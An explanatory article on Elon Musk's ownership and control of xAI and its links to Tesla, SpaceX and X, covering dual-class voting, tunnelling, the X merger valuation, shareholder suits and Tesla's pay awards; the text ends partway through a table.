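# Elon Musk's ownership of xAI and its ties to Tesla, SpaceX and X

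## The companies, and the difference between owning and controlling

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded with eleven researchers in March 2023. It makes Grok, a family of AI models that answer questions, write code and generate images and video. Musk also runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and owned the social network X before xAI took it over in March 2025. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public four months later, so that an investor who wants a piece of xAI now buys SpaceX stock. Musk controlled xAI at every stage.

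Tesla makes electric cars and large batteries. Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning incorporated it in 2003. Musk led an investment round the following year and has been chief executive since 2008. Its shares have traded publicly since 2010. Tesla is the only company described here that is not part of SpaceX, although the two were negotiating a merger in late 2026.

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 to build rockets. It now also runs Starlink, which sells satellite internet access, and has had an AI business since it bought xAI. In 2025, the connectivity business (mostly Starlink) made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, while the AI business lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its share sale. AI revenue has grown quickly since. SpaceX took in $7.81 billion from April to June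 2026, with $4.29 billion from connectivity, $2.56 billion from AI and $962 million from space, as Axios reported in *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026).

Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and renamed it X the next year. xAI released the first version of Grok in November 2023 and built it into X, and many people know the model mainly through X. In its prospectus, SpaceX describes X as a source of data for its AI products and a channel for distributing them, and estimates that X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026. About 117 million of them used Grok's AI features. xAI trains the models in its own Colossus data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee.

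| Date | Name in use | Who owned xAI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | xAI | Musk, later joined by private investors |
| March 2025 | xAI | X.AI Holdings Corp., a new parent that also owned X; Musk and private investors held its shares |
| February 2026 | xAI | SpaceX, then still a private company |
| June 2026 | xAI | SpaceX, now listed on the Nasdaq exchange |
| July 2026 | SpaceXAI | SpaceX |
| October to December 2026 | SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI | SpaceX |

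The latest name follows President Trump's call for the world to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Musk agreed immediately when a user of X asked on October 4 about renaming the company to match, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). Names are a poor guide to ownership. Grok's users had a contract with xAI, L.L.C. under xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) and with X.AI LLC under xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect in April, two months after SpaceX became the owner. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated October 27, the contract is with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a legal name that does include SpaceX.

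### Stake and control

A person's economic stake in a company is the share of its value that they own. A person has voting control if they have enough votes to decide shareholder matters alone, whatever their economic stake. The most important of these matters is electing directors, because directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive.

In a company where every share carries one vote, control takes more than half of the shares. Many founders keep control with fewer by creating two kinds of share. Suppose a company has 100 shares, each with the same claim on its value. Ninety carry one vote each, and the founder owns the other ten, which carry ten votes each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, and wins every ballot that a simple majority decides, with an economic stake of only 10%. If the company loses $1,000 in value, the founder bears $100 of the loss and the other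 shareholders bear $900, but they cannot vote the founder out even if they all agree.

A founder whose shares carry ten votes each, against one for an ordinary share, can outvote all the other shareholders with any stake above one eleventh, or about 9.1%. A founder who owns a fraction *s* of all the shares has a majority of the votes when 10*s* is greater than 1 − *s*. In the example, the company could sell nine more ordinary shares to raise money and the founder would still hold a majority, but selling ten would produce a tie.

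SpaceX's Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Musk's holdings of both classes give him more than four fifths of the votes.

Pyramids and cross-shareholdings can produce the same result. In a pyramid, a person holds 51% of one company, which in turn holds 51% of a second. The person controls both but owns only 26% of the second company's value (51% of 51%). In a cross-shareholding, companies hold shares in one another, so a controller votes with stock that the companies paid for. In *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership and Dual Class Equity*, Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000) analyzed all of these arrangements together because each allows complete control with less than half of the economic stake. They were mainly interested in agency costs, the losses that owners suffer when the person in charge has different interests. They argue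 that these costs can be ten times as large under such structures as under a controller who owns most of the company.

To see why, suppose a decision destroys $100 of the toy company's value but brings the founder a private benefit, such as a profit in another business. A founder with a 10% stake loses $10 through the shares, so any private benefit above $10 makes the decision worthwhile. A founder with 60% would lose $60, and would turn down most of the deals the first founder would accept. Bebchuk and colleagues are describing what such structures make possible, though, and many founders with ten-vote shares have made their fellow shareholders rich.

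### One person on both sides of a deal

Two companies are under common control when the same person controls both. If one woman holds most of the votes in both a bakery and a flour mill, they are under common control, even if hundreds of other people own shares in each.

SpaceX classifies both xAI's takeover of X and its own purchase of xAI as transactions "between entities under common control". It therefore recast its past accounts to include the earlier results of X and xAI, which is why it reports an AI loss for 2025, before it owned xAI.

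A related-party transaction is a deal between a company and its own directors, executives or large shareholders, or with another of their companies. If the bakery rents its shop from its finance director, the lease is a related-party transaction. Such deals are common and often sensible. The director may own the best-placed shop in town and charge a fair rent. Investors want to know about them because the director gains from a high rent but is also partly responsible for keeping the bakery's costs down.

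When the bakery buys flour from the mill, the deal is a related-party transaction between companies under common control. Strangers would bargain, and either could walk away, so the price they agreed on would be some evidence of what the flour is worth. Here the same woman can set the price for both sides. An outsider can at least look up the market price of flour, but a company whose shares are not publicly traded has no market price. X, xAI and SpaceX were all in that position when X and xAI were acquired.

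A mispriced deal between two companies would matter little to their controller if she owned the same fraction of both, since she would lose through one company exactly what she gained through the other. Usually the fractions differ. Suppose a controller owns 20% of one company and 60% of another, and the first overpays the second by $100 for a building, a license or a block of shares.

| | Effect of moving $100 from the first company to the second |
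|---|---|
| Controller, through his 20% of the first company | loses $20 |
| Controller, through his 60% of the second company | gains $60 |
| Other owners of the first company | lose $80 |
| Other owners of the second company | gain $40 |

The controller is $40 better off, though neither company has produced anything. In general, his gain is the amount transferred multiplied by the difference between his ownership fractions in the two companies. If the money went the other way, he would lose the same amount. Even if $60 of the $100 went to fees, he would lose $20 and gain $24, leaving him $4 better off. Value can also move without a cash payment. When one company buys another with newly issued shares, paying too many or too few shifts value between the two groups of owners.

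Economists call this tunnelling (Johnson, LaPorta and colleagues, *Tunneling*, 2000). It is hard to observe because a controller who overpays for a building will have a valuation that supports the price. In *Ferreting Out Tunneling* (2002), Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan looked for it indirectly by studying how earnings shocks spread through Indian business groups, which are families of companies under one owner. Suppose a rise in steel prices should add a certain amount to every steelmaker's profits. If a group's owner is tunnelling, part of that gain will be missing from a steelmaker in which he has a small stake and will appear at a sister company in which he has a large one. Bertrand and colleagues found a significant amount of tunnelling, much of it in the parts of profit that do not come from a firm's ordinary operations.

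*A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups* (2010) disputes that finding. It argues that a firm's governance must be judged together with its business strategy, and when it analysed both for Indian business groups, it found that the groups were, on average, not tunnelling. The incentive in the table follows from arithmetic, but whether controllers act on it is disputed even in India, where economists have studied the question most closely. A controller who plans to raise more money from outside investors has a good reason to treat the current ones decently. Unequal stakes therefore justify no more than checking the price of a deal.

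The usual protections are a committee of directors with no ties to the controlling shareholder, an independent valuation and a vote among the other shareholders. Where the controlling shareholder elects the board, the committee's members owe him their seats, which can make them less independent.

Stakes can also change after a deal because of how companies pay their executives. A milestone award is a grant of shares that an executive earns only by reaching set targets, such as a market value. Suppose the bakery has 100 shares and is worth $1,000, and it promises its manager five new shares on the day it is worth $2,000. The manager has nothing at $1,999, but at $2,000 he owns five of 105 shares, worth about $95. He will care a great deal about the last few dollars, perhaps more than about the bakery's health in ten years. A bakery that issues new shares to buy a rival of equal size will double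 its market value without making any shareholder richer, so a careful contract adjusts the target for acquisitions. If someone controls two companies and has a milestone award at one of them, his current stake in that company understates how much he would gain from a rise in its share price.

### Where safety comes in

A safety decision is a choice about the testing, safeguards, release, restriction or safety staffing of an AI model, such as whether to hold back a new version of Grok for another month of tests. Such a decision costs owners money in proportion to their shares, although it does not move money from one company to another as the sale of an overpriced building does. If the month's delay costs $100 in lost sales, an owner with 10% bears $10 of it and an owner with 60% bears $60. The harm from a badly tested model may fall largely on people who own no shares.

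A large stake doesn't necessarily make an owner reckless, because an owner with 60% also bears 60% of the loss from any fine, lawsuit or lost customer that follows a bad release. In that respect, they have more reason to be careful than an owner with 10%. Links between companies complicate these incentives. A release that loses money at the AI company might bring users to a social network under the same controller, or lift a parent company's share price towards a milestone. A scandal could damage all three companies.

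Understanding xAI's safety decisions requires knowing who makes them and what that person gains or loses by them. Voting control gives Musk the power to choose the directors and, through them, the managers, but it does not show who approved a particular release or whether anyone advised against it. What Musk stood to gain or lose by a decision depends on what he owned in each company that day and what he would receive if that company's value rose.

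## 2023 and 2024: Musk starts xAI outside Tesla

X.AI Corp. filed its articles of incorporation in Nevada on March 9, 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a page from the state's online business register. Later that month, Musk signed an open letter asking AI developers for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He announced xAI in July, with a research team led by Igor Babuschkin, formerly of Google DeepMind. Musk presented the company partly as a safety project, arguing that a "politically correct" AI would be dangerous and that xAI would build a "maximally truth-seeking" one instead.

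### A public benefit that shareholders could drop

xAI began as a benefit corporation (many states say "public-benefit corporation"), a company that seeks profit but also commits itself to a wider purpose. The Decoder quoted xAI's purpose as to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada already allows the directors of any company to consider employees, customers and society when they make a decision. In a benefit corporation they must do so. If xAI's directors had debated whether to delay a model for more testing, the law would have obliged them to think about people outside the company, though it would not have told them how much weight to give those people.

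The Decoder also reported that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its impact every year and to publish a report. But Nevada's law, like benefit-corporation laws generally, lets only the company, its directors and its shareholders sue over the stated purpose, so a Grok user or a neighbor of a data center could not have brought a case. Shareholders can also end benefit-corporation status by voting to amend the articles, so the status could restrain Musk only if his fellow investors wanted it to.

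xAI had dropped the status by May 9, 2024, and announced nothing. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI with Anthropic among the AI companies that had chosen the form. The change became widely known in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from Nevada records. xAI does not appear to have given a public reason.

The company closed a $6 billion funding round less than three weeks after that date in May, and the new investors may have preferred a conventional company. That is a guess from the timing, and Anthropic has raised far more as a public-benefit corporation. Musk was suing OpenAI that same month, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. Dropping public-benefit status probably made little practical difference, because no outsider could have enforced the duty to weigh the public's interests, but a yearly public report would have given outsiders some account of how xAI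 did so.

### Tesla was an AI company too

Tesla was developing a humanoid robot and software to drive its cars, and it was building large computers to train both. Musk had told investors for years to value Tesla as an AI company, which helps explain why its shares were priced more like a technology company's than a carmaker's. He had also tried and failed to merge Tesla with OpenAI, which he had co-founded. In 2023, chatbots and self-driving systems both required engineers and Nvidia chips that were in very short supply.

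In January 2024, ten months after founding xAI, Musk wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of its votes. Otherwise, he would prefer to build such products elsewhere. He said he wanted enough votes to be influential, but few enough that the other shareholders could still overrule him. He owned about 13% of Tesla at the time, having sold many shares to pay for Twitter. He said he would accept a second class of shares with extra votes, but had been told that a Delaware company could not create one after going public.

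Musk framed his demand for 25% of Tesla in terms of votes, but Tesla has only one class of common stock, so enough shares to reach 25% would also have nearly doubled his economic stake. At 13%, he gained $13 from every $100 of value that an AI product added to Tesla, while at xAI he would have gained perhaps $50. That gave him a reason to build the product at xAI even if he had no interest in votes. His stated reason may still have been the real one, since a founder with 13% of a company can be outvoted by the other shareholders, and it is reasonable to worry about who would then control a large number of robots.

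Tesla's shareholders could also read the statement as a threat. Tesla's share price rested partly on AI products that its chief executive was now offering to build for someone else. Two weeks later a Delaware judge struck down his 2018 pay package, which would have taken him above 20%. (The state's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025.)

### The 12,000 chips

Musk had already moved some of Tesla's resources to another of his companies. In December 2023 he had Nvidia send X 12,000 chips reserved for Tesla. They were H100s, which most AI developers then used for training. CNBC reported the swap in June 2024, citing internal Nvidia emails. According to a December message, Musk was prioritizing X's computing cluster over Tesla's, and Tesla would in exchange get the 12,000 H100s that X had ordered for January and June. CNBC estimated that the swap delayed Tesla's delivery of more than $500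 million worth of chips by months.

Musk replied that Tesla had no place to switch the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. He wrote that an extension to Tesla's Texas factory was almost finished and would hold 50,000 H100s.

If he was right, the swap cost Tesla nothing and may have saved it about $12.5 million, the value of putting off a $500 million payment for six months at 5% interest. But Musk told investors in April 2024 that Tesla had about 35,000 H100s running, and Tesla reported that it had more than doubled its training capacity in the first three months of that year. Tesla was therefore installing chips elsewhere while the Texas extension was still under construction. Those sites may have had no room for 12,000 more. An outsider would need to compare Tesla's available space and power with its chip deliveries month by month to find out, and Tesla has not published those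 figures.

During a chip shortage, when a few months' lead was valuable, X gained an earlier place in Nvidia's queue and Tesla got its chips later. Each company bought its chips from Nvidia and neither paid the other, so a search for overpriced deals between Musk's companies would not have found the change. Musk owned most of X but a much smaller share of Tesla, so he stood to gain more from X's lead than he lost through Tesla's delay, unless the delay hurt Tesla several times as much as the lead helped X.

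### The suits over xAI's founding

Tesla's shareholders were due to vote on June 13, 2024, on moving the company's legal home from Delaware to Texas. Rhode Island's public pension fund sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware three days before the vote. The Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two individual investors sued on the day of the vote. Their suits are derivative, which means shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any award goes to the company.

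Both complaints accuse Musk of breaching his duties to Tesla by founding xAI and hiring Tesla employees for it (Delaware Court of Chancery, *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, 2026). The Cleveland plaintiffs also allege that he diverted chips to X and xAI and used Tesla's data to develop xAI's products. They count at least 11 employees who left Tesla for xAI (National Technology News, *Musk faces Tesla shareholder lawsuit over alleged AI company diversion*) and cite his threat to build AI outside Tesla (Electrek, 2024). They want damages for Tesla and want Musk to give up his equity in xAI (Ars Technica, 2024).

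That second remedy comes from an old rule against taking a company's business opportunities for oneself. In the leading Delaware case, *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the president of Loft, a candy company, had bought the Pepsi-Cola business for himself and built it up with Loft's money and staff. The court made him hand his Pepsi shares to Loft. Under the test that grew out of the case, an executive must leave an opportunity to the company if the company can afford it, it falls within the company's line of business, the company has an interest in it or reasonably expects to get it, and taking it would put the executive in conflict with his duties.

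Tesla could have afforded xAI. It ended 2023 with about $29 billion in cash and short-term investments, while xAI raised $135 million from outside investors that year. It is much less clear whether a chatbot company fell within Tesla's line of business. The plaintiffs rely on Musk's own statements, and they argue in their complaint that he and Tesla had promoted AI for years as the key to the company's future, Quartz reported. Musk's attempt to merge Tesla with OpenAI also helps their case because it suggests that he once thought general AI research belonged inside Tesla. A defendant could answer that Tesla's AI controls machines and that its investors never expected it to sell a chatbot.

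Much would also depend on what Tesla's directors knew. If a board hears of an opportunity and turns it down, the executive is usually free to pursue it. A company can also give up its claim to such opportunities in advance, as SpaceX did in its charter before its share sale. The Cleveland complaint treats the board's attitude as part of the wrong, calling it "preposterous" that a chief executive could start a competitor "with the evident approval of his board" and then move talent and resources to it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024).

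Musk gave his main public defence of starting xAI outside Tesla on Tesla's earnings call in July 2024. He told investors that the researchers he wanted were interested only in artificial general intelligence and would not have come to Tesla under any circumstances. He said they were going to work at a startup whether or not he was part of it. He had made a similar point that April about a Tesla engineer who moved to xAI. Musk wrote that the engineer had been about to join OpenAI, so Tesla was going to lose him anyway.

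If that is true, it weakens the claim considerably, because Tesla cannot have lost a business it had no means of building. But it does not explain why Tesla got no shares in the startup. Tesla could have invested the $135 million itself and let the researchers work in a separate company with their own stock. Musk was running Tesla and was also the main attraction for anyone joining xAI, so he was best placed to arrange this. Tesla bought xAI shares only in 2026, when they cost far more.

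No court has decided who is right. A few hours after the Cleveland suit was filed, Tesla's shareholders approved the move to Texas and a bylaw that sends derivative suits to Texas courts. In April 2026 the chief judge of the Delaware court, whom lawyers for Musk and Tesla had accused of bias, reassigned the litigation by drawing Scrabble tiles from a bag, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026). Nine days after taking over, the new judge, Vice Chancellor Bonnie David, dismissed both suits and an earlier one about Musk's sales of Tesla stock. She enforced the bylaw because Tesla had proposed it publicly before anyone sued and the shareholders had then voted for it, but she did not address whether founding xAI was a breach of duty.

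The investors appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on May 13 (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk*, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled by early December. If the investors lose, they can try again in Texas, where companies can now restrict derivative suits (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware*, 2026). In 2025, Tesla adopted a bylaw that requires anyone bringing such a suit to hold at least 3% of its shares, a stake worth tens of billions of dollars. If the bylaw applies to a refiled case, few shareholders other than Musk and the largest fund managers could bring one.

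### What Musk owned

When the Cleveland plaintiffs asked for Musk's stake in xAI, no public record showed how large it was. A private American company that sells shares to investors files a notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The notice lists the amount raised and the names of directors and executives, but not the shareholders or the sizes of their stakes. In its December 2023 notice, xAI reported that it had raised $134.7 million and hoped to raise up to $1 billion. It raised $6 billion in each of two rounds in 2024, from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, Fidelity and BlackRock.

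The reported valuations give a rough upper limit on Musk's stake. When a company sells new shares, the buyers get a fraction of the company equal to the amount raised divided by its value after the round, and everyone else's fraction shrinks accordingly.

| Round | Raised | Reported value after the round | Fraction sold | What remains of an initial 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | $134.7 million | $673 million | 20% | 80% |
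| May 2024 | $6 billion | $24 billion | 25% | 60% |
| December 2024 | $6 billion | $50 billion | 12% | 52.8% |

If Musk had started with every share and bought none of the new ones, he would have held at most about 53% at the end of 2024. He almost certainly started with less, because researchers who leave good jobs for a startup expect stock. Musk also announced in November 2023 that X's investors would own 25% of xAI, though much of that would have been his, since he was X's largest investor. Press estimates from the period put his stake at around half. The assumption above that he gains $50 from $100 of value at xAI is based on those estimates, and the true figure could be quite a bit higher or lower.

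At the end of 2023 Musk's Tesla shares were worth roughly $100 billion, so a 1% fall in Tesla's price would have cost him about $1 billion, more than the reported value of all of xAI. He therefore had good reason not to alarm Tesla's shareholders for xAI's sake. That reason weakened as xAI grew. By December 2024 half of xAI was worth $25 billion on paper, though his Tesla shares were still worth several times as much.

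Musk's voting power is harder to estimate than his financial stake. xAI may have had shares with extra votes, and investors who put in billions often negotiate board seats or vetoes over major decisions, but xAI published no such terms. The common-control label in SpaceX's accounts implies that Musk could outvote everyone else at xAI by March 2025. It does not show whether any investor had a contractual right to block his decisions in 2023 or 2024, such as the release of a new version of Grok.

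## March 2025: xAI takes over X

On March 28, 2025, Musk posted on X that xAI had acquired X in an all-stock deal. He valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, which was $45 billion less $12 billion of debt.

Legally, a new parent company, X.AI Holdings Corp., acquired both xAI and X and paid with its own shares, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Shareholders of the original xAI company received one new share for each old one, and X's shareholders received 2.776 for each of theirs. Everyone got the same class of share as before, so holders of shares with extra votes kept those votes.

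### What each side received

X was valued at $33 billion of the combined $113 billion, which entitled its shareholders to 29.2% of the new company. Different valuations would have changed the split. The last row uses xAI's $50 billion valuation from December 2024, when it last completed a large sale of shares.

| Values used | Combined value | X's shareholders receive | xAI's shareholders receive |
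|---|---|---|---|
| xAI $80 billion, X $33 billion (announced) | $113 billion | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| xAI $80 billion, X $20 billion | $100 billion | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| xAI $50 billion, X $33 billion | $83 billion | 39.8% | 60.2% |

The split depends only on the ratio of the two values. If Musk had doubled both, every shareholder would have ended up with the same fraction.

If X was really worth $20 billion and xAI $80 billion, X's shareholders would have received 29.2% of a $100 billion company, or $29.2 billion, and xAI's shareholders would have lost the $9.2 billion difference. An outside investor's 1% stake in xAI would have fallen from $800 million to $708 million, while a 1% stake in X would have risen from $200 million to $292 million. If X was instead worth $33 billion and xAI only $50 billion, X's shareholders would have lost about $8.8 billion.

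How Musk himself fared in the deal depended on the difference between his stakes in xAI and X, which neither company published. Press estimates gave him about half of xAI before the deal. McIntyre (2025), in *Musk’s SpaceX Is Worth $400 Billion, xAI Worth $200 Billion*, put his share of the merged company at 59% but named no source. Forbes' early 2026 estimate of 49%, reported in Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s Fortune Crosses $800 bn*, is roughly compatible, since xAI had sold more shares by then. If Musk owned half of xAI before the deal and 59% of the merged company after it, he must have owned about 81% of X.

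With those stakes, valuing X at $33 billion instead of $20 billion would have gained Musk $7.5 billion through X and cost him $4.6 billion through xAI, a net gain of $2.9 billion. He therefore had a reason to prefer a high value for X, but not an overwhelming one, since the gain was less than 1% of his fortune at the time. On the same figures, the deal raised his share of any profit or loss from Grok from about 50% to 59%.

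The $113 billion total also counts some value twice, because X already owned part of xAI. X had received a 25% stake in return for its data, and later share sales had reduced it to around 12%, according to *All in the Family* (Davis, 2025), a presentation by a managing director of the valuation firm Mercer Capital. At xAI's $80 billion valuation, the stake was worth $9.6 billion. Counting the stake only once lowers the combined value to $103.4 billion and raises the portion that went to X's shareholders to about 32%. It also means that Musk valued the social network, without its xAI shares, at only $23.4 billion after debt.

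### Who chose the values

Musk announced the values, and nobody has publicly explained how he or his advisers arrived at them. Davis traces them to two fundraising efforts. X had just raised about $1 billion at a valuation of roughly $32 billion, and Musk reportedly took part, according to Outlook Business' *Musk’s xAI Buys X at $33 Billion Valuation*. Turner (2025) reported in *Musk says his xAI startup bought X at $33 billion valuation* that xAI had been sounding out investors about a round at a $75 billion valuation. Some outlets described that round as a completed $10 billion sale, but SpaceX's list of xAI's preferred shares shows no matching sale. The $75 billion was probably still an asking price when Musk chose $80 billion.

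Techdirt's *The X/xAI Shell Game* quotes the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who found both valuations "reasonably plausible" but noted that no independent buyer and seller had clearly tested them. He also suspected that X's fundraising might have been meant to support a merger price. In June 2025, xAI arranged a sale of employees' shares that valued the merged company at $113 billion. That gives some support to the combined valuation but doesn't establish how much of it came from X.

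Morgan Stanley advised both companies on the deal. Sullivan & Cromwell's *xAI and X Merge in a $113 Billion Transaction* (2025) lists Musk, xAI and X as the law firm's clients. Normally each side would hire its own advisers to argue for a better price. Davis did not know of any committee of independent directors at either company and thought it unlikely that Morgan Stanley had given a formal opinion that the exchange ratio was fair.

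Musk was a director of both companies and held a majority of the votes in each, so he could win any ordinary shareholder vote on his own. *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*, a Reuters report by Bensinger from the same day, cites a single anonymous xAI investor who said Musk told investors about the deal but did not ask for their approval. If investors had no say in a $33 billion acquisition, they probably had no veto over the release of a new version of Grok either.

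Few investors seem to have minded the merger. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, who described his companies as the second-largest investor in both X and xAI, said that he had asked for it and expected his holdings to be worth $4 billion to $5 billion. Fidelity, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz also owned shares in both companies, so any mispricing would have affected them less. Semafor argued that people invest in Musk's companies because they believe in his vision, and that his shareholders did not share the critics' ethical concerns.

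Investors who owned xAI but not X had the most reason to object. Davis knew of no lawsuit by mid-2025, and suggested that shareholders might have signed agreements that ruled one out. A suit would also have been difficult because both companies were incorporated in Nevada, where a shareholder who wants damages from a director generally has to prove intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. The absence of a suit is therefore weak evidence that the price was fair. Delaware courts have often required a controlling shareholder in Musk's position to prove that both the price and the process were fair. Musk met that standard in 2022, when a Delaware judge ruled for him in a shareholder suit over Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar company in which he owned about 22%.

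### Back to the price of Twitter

Musk had paid $44 billion for Twitter in 2022, including debt, so the comparable figure for 2025 is the $45 billion that also includes debt. The analyst Gil Luria told Reuters that it was no coincidence that the new figure was $1 billion higher. The shareholders' part changed little, from $33.5 billion in 2022 to $33 billion in 2025. But by 2025 X also owned $9.6 billion of xAI shares. Without them, Musk was valuing the social network at about $35 billion including debt, a fifth less than he had paid.

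Outside investors had valued X's shares at much less than the $33 billion Musk said they were worth in March 2025. Fidelity, which owned a small stake, had marked it down by nearly 80% by the autumn of 2024. In September, Sherwood News put the resulting value of X at $9.4 billion, but it appears to have applied the markdown to the full $44 billion, including debt. Applying it to the shareholders' $33.5 billion gives about $7 billion. By December, according to iTiger's *Elon Musk just had his own Liberation Day*, Fidelity's markdown had eased to almost 72%, which implies that the shares were worth about $9.4 billion.

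Debt explains part of the jump. If a business with $12 billion of debt doubles in value from $22 billion to $44 billion, the shareholders' stake more than triples, from $10 billion to $32 billion. X's xAI shares had also risen, from $5.4 billion at the December 2024 share price to $9.6 billion at the merger valuation. That $4.2 billion gain was less than a fifth of the increase since December, so most of the increase had to come from the social network itself.

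X was showing signs of recovery. Advertisers had begun to return as Musk gained influence in the Trump administration, and in early 2025 the banks that had financed the Twitter purchase finally sold their loans at modest discounts. The buyers were risking their own money, so the sale is better evidence of X's value than a valuation chosen by Musk. But X needs to be worth only a little more than its debt for lenders to be repaid, so the sale cannot show whether the shares were worth $10 billion or $33 billion.

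By May 2026, after SpaceX had bought xAI, Twitter's backers stood to earn nearly 200% on their investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Backers’ Patience Repaid With $100 Billion SpaceX Stake* (2026). That return does not show whether the 2025 split was fair, because xAI's other investors would have owned more of the same company if Musk had valued X at $20 billion.

### What xAI gained and what it took on

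xAI's most obvious gain was data from X, whose users constantly post about current events. xAI can use these posts to train Grok and to answer questions about the news. It already had access to them, so the merger mainly gave it control. According to Turner, the analyst Shweta Khajuria pointed out that xAI could now restrict or cut off other companies' access. In June 2025, X changed its terms to forbid outside developers from training AI models on its posts. The merger also ended a conflict between the two companies' shareholders, since a low price for X's data had helped xAI's owners at the expense of X's.

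Through X, xAI could also release a new version of Grok to a large audience immediately, without persuading people to install another app. This meant that a badly tested version could reach X's users before its problems were caught, as happened in July 2025.

The third gain was revenue. X sold $1.73 billion of advertising in 2024, 26% less than in 2023 but still about two thirds of the two companies' combined revenue. The research firm Emarketer expected X's ad sales to grow by 16.5% in 2025, but SpaceX later reported growth of about 7%. xAI's owners also had a new reason to be careful with Grok, because they would now share the loss if its answers drove advertisers away from X.

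In exchange, xAI's owners took on a heavily indebted company. X owed about $6.5 billion at a floating rate and nearly $6 billion more at rates that it was converting to a fixed 9.5%. At the effective rates SpaceX reported for the end of 2025, the two loans cost about $1.35 billion a year. X's earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation were $1.2 billion in 2024, and Davis describes the fourth-quarter part of that as "heavily adjusted". At that level, X's earnings could not cover its interest, let alone help pay to train Grok. But executives at both companies thought a combined company could raise money more easily, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Maginative's *Musk Combines xAI and X in Mega Merger Valued Over $110 Billion*.

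xAI also took on X's legal risks. The European Commission had been investigating X since December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or about $175 million based on X's 2024 revenue. Two weeks after the merger, Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok. In the United States, a law called Section 230 protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users write, but it may not cover text written by a company's own chatbot.

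X remained a separate subsidiary, which limited its parent's exposure to these problems. A subsidiary's past liabilities do not necessarily become its parent's, as the lawyer Gary Simon said about SpaceX's similar purchase of xAI a year later, according to his firm, Hughes Hubbard (2026). X's lenders likewise had a claim on X's assets. The parent's shareholders could still lose the value of their stake in X.

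### Why the price is missing from the accounts

When a company buys a business from an unrelated owner, it records the assets at their current value and usually records the rest of the price as goodwill. If the business later does worse than expected, the company has to write the goodwill down, and investors can see that it paid too much.

Musk already controlled both X and xAI, so SpaceX accounts for the merger as a reorganization of his businesses. It therefore carries X's assets at their old book values and recorded no new goodwill for the merger. The accounts do not record the $33 billion as a purchase price, so the auditor's approval of them is not evidence that the price was fair.

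Even if xAI overpaid for X, the accounts will never include a write-down of the price it paid. They do include a $3.8 billion write-down of the Twitter brand, which Musk acquired when he bought the company from its public shareholders in 2022 and abandoned in 2023.

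## 2025: Tesla's share award for Musk and its vote on investing in xAI

On November 6, 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a milestone award that could give Musk about 424 million more shares by September 2035. The press called it a $1 trillion pay package. At the same meeting, a proposal for Tesla to invest in xAI failed, although it drew more votes in favor than against.

Tesla made the award in response to Musk's January 2024 demand for about 25% of its votes. His threat to build AI outside Tesla was stronger by late 2025 because xAI now owned large data centers and a social network.

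### The awards of 2018 and August 2025

In 2018 Tesla gave Musk options to buy about 304 million shares at $23.34 each (adjusted for later stock splits), which he would earn as the company's market value rose. Tesla's value then grew twelvefold (Fortune, 2025). A shareholder sued over the award, and in January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery canceled it. She found that Musk had in effect controlled the negotiations over his pay and that Tesla had not properly informed the shareholders who approved it. Shareholders approved the award again that June, but in December she declined to change her ruling.

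Tesla appealed, and in August 2025, while the appeal was pending, it gave Musk an interim award of 96 million shares. The board called it a "good faith" payment. Tesla charged $23.34 per share, the same price as for the 2018 options, and Musk would lose the interim shares if the courts restored those options.

The Delaware Supreme Court restored the 2018 award in December 2025. Electrek (2026) reported that the court held full cancellation was too extreme and that leaving Musk unpaid for six years of work would be inequitable. Tesla revoked the interim award on April 21, 2026, and registered the 304 million shares three days later in its *Form S-8* (2026). Musk exercised the options in June. *Elon Musk Exercises 2018 Stock Options Award, Boosts Stake In EV Giant* (Ashraf, 2026) reports that his new shares stay restricted until January 2028 and that he must keep a senior job at Tesla until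 then. He must also hold the shares for five years. When shareholders voted in November 2025, they could not know that the 2018 award would survive and that the 2025 award would come on top of it.

### Twelve parts, each with two conditions

Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) contains the full agreement, which splits the award into twelve equal parts of about 35.3 million shares each. Musk earns a part when Tesla reaches a set market value and meets a set number of operating goals. The market value must average at least that level over both six months and 30 days, so a brief jump in the share price is not enough.

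| Part | Market value | Operating goals met in total | Share price needed | Musk's total gain from the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.0 trillion | 1 | $507 | $6 billion |
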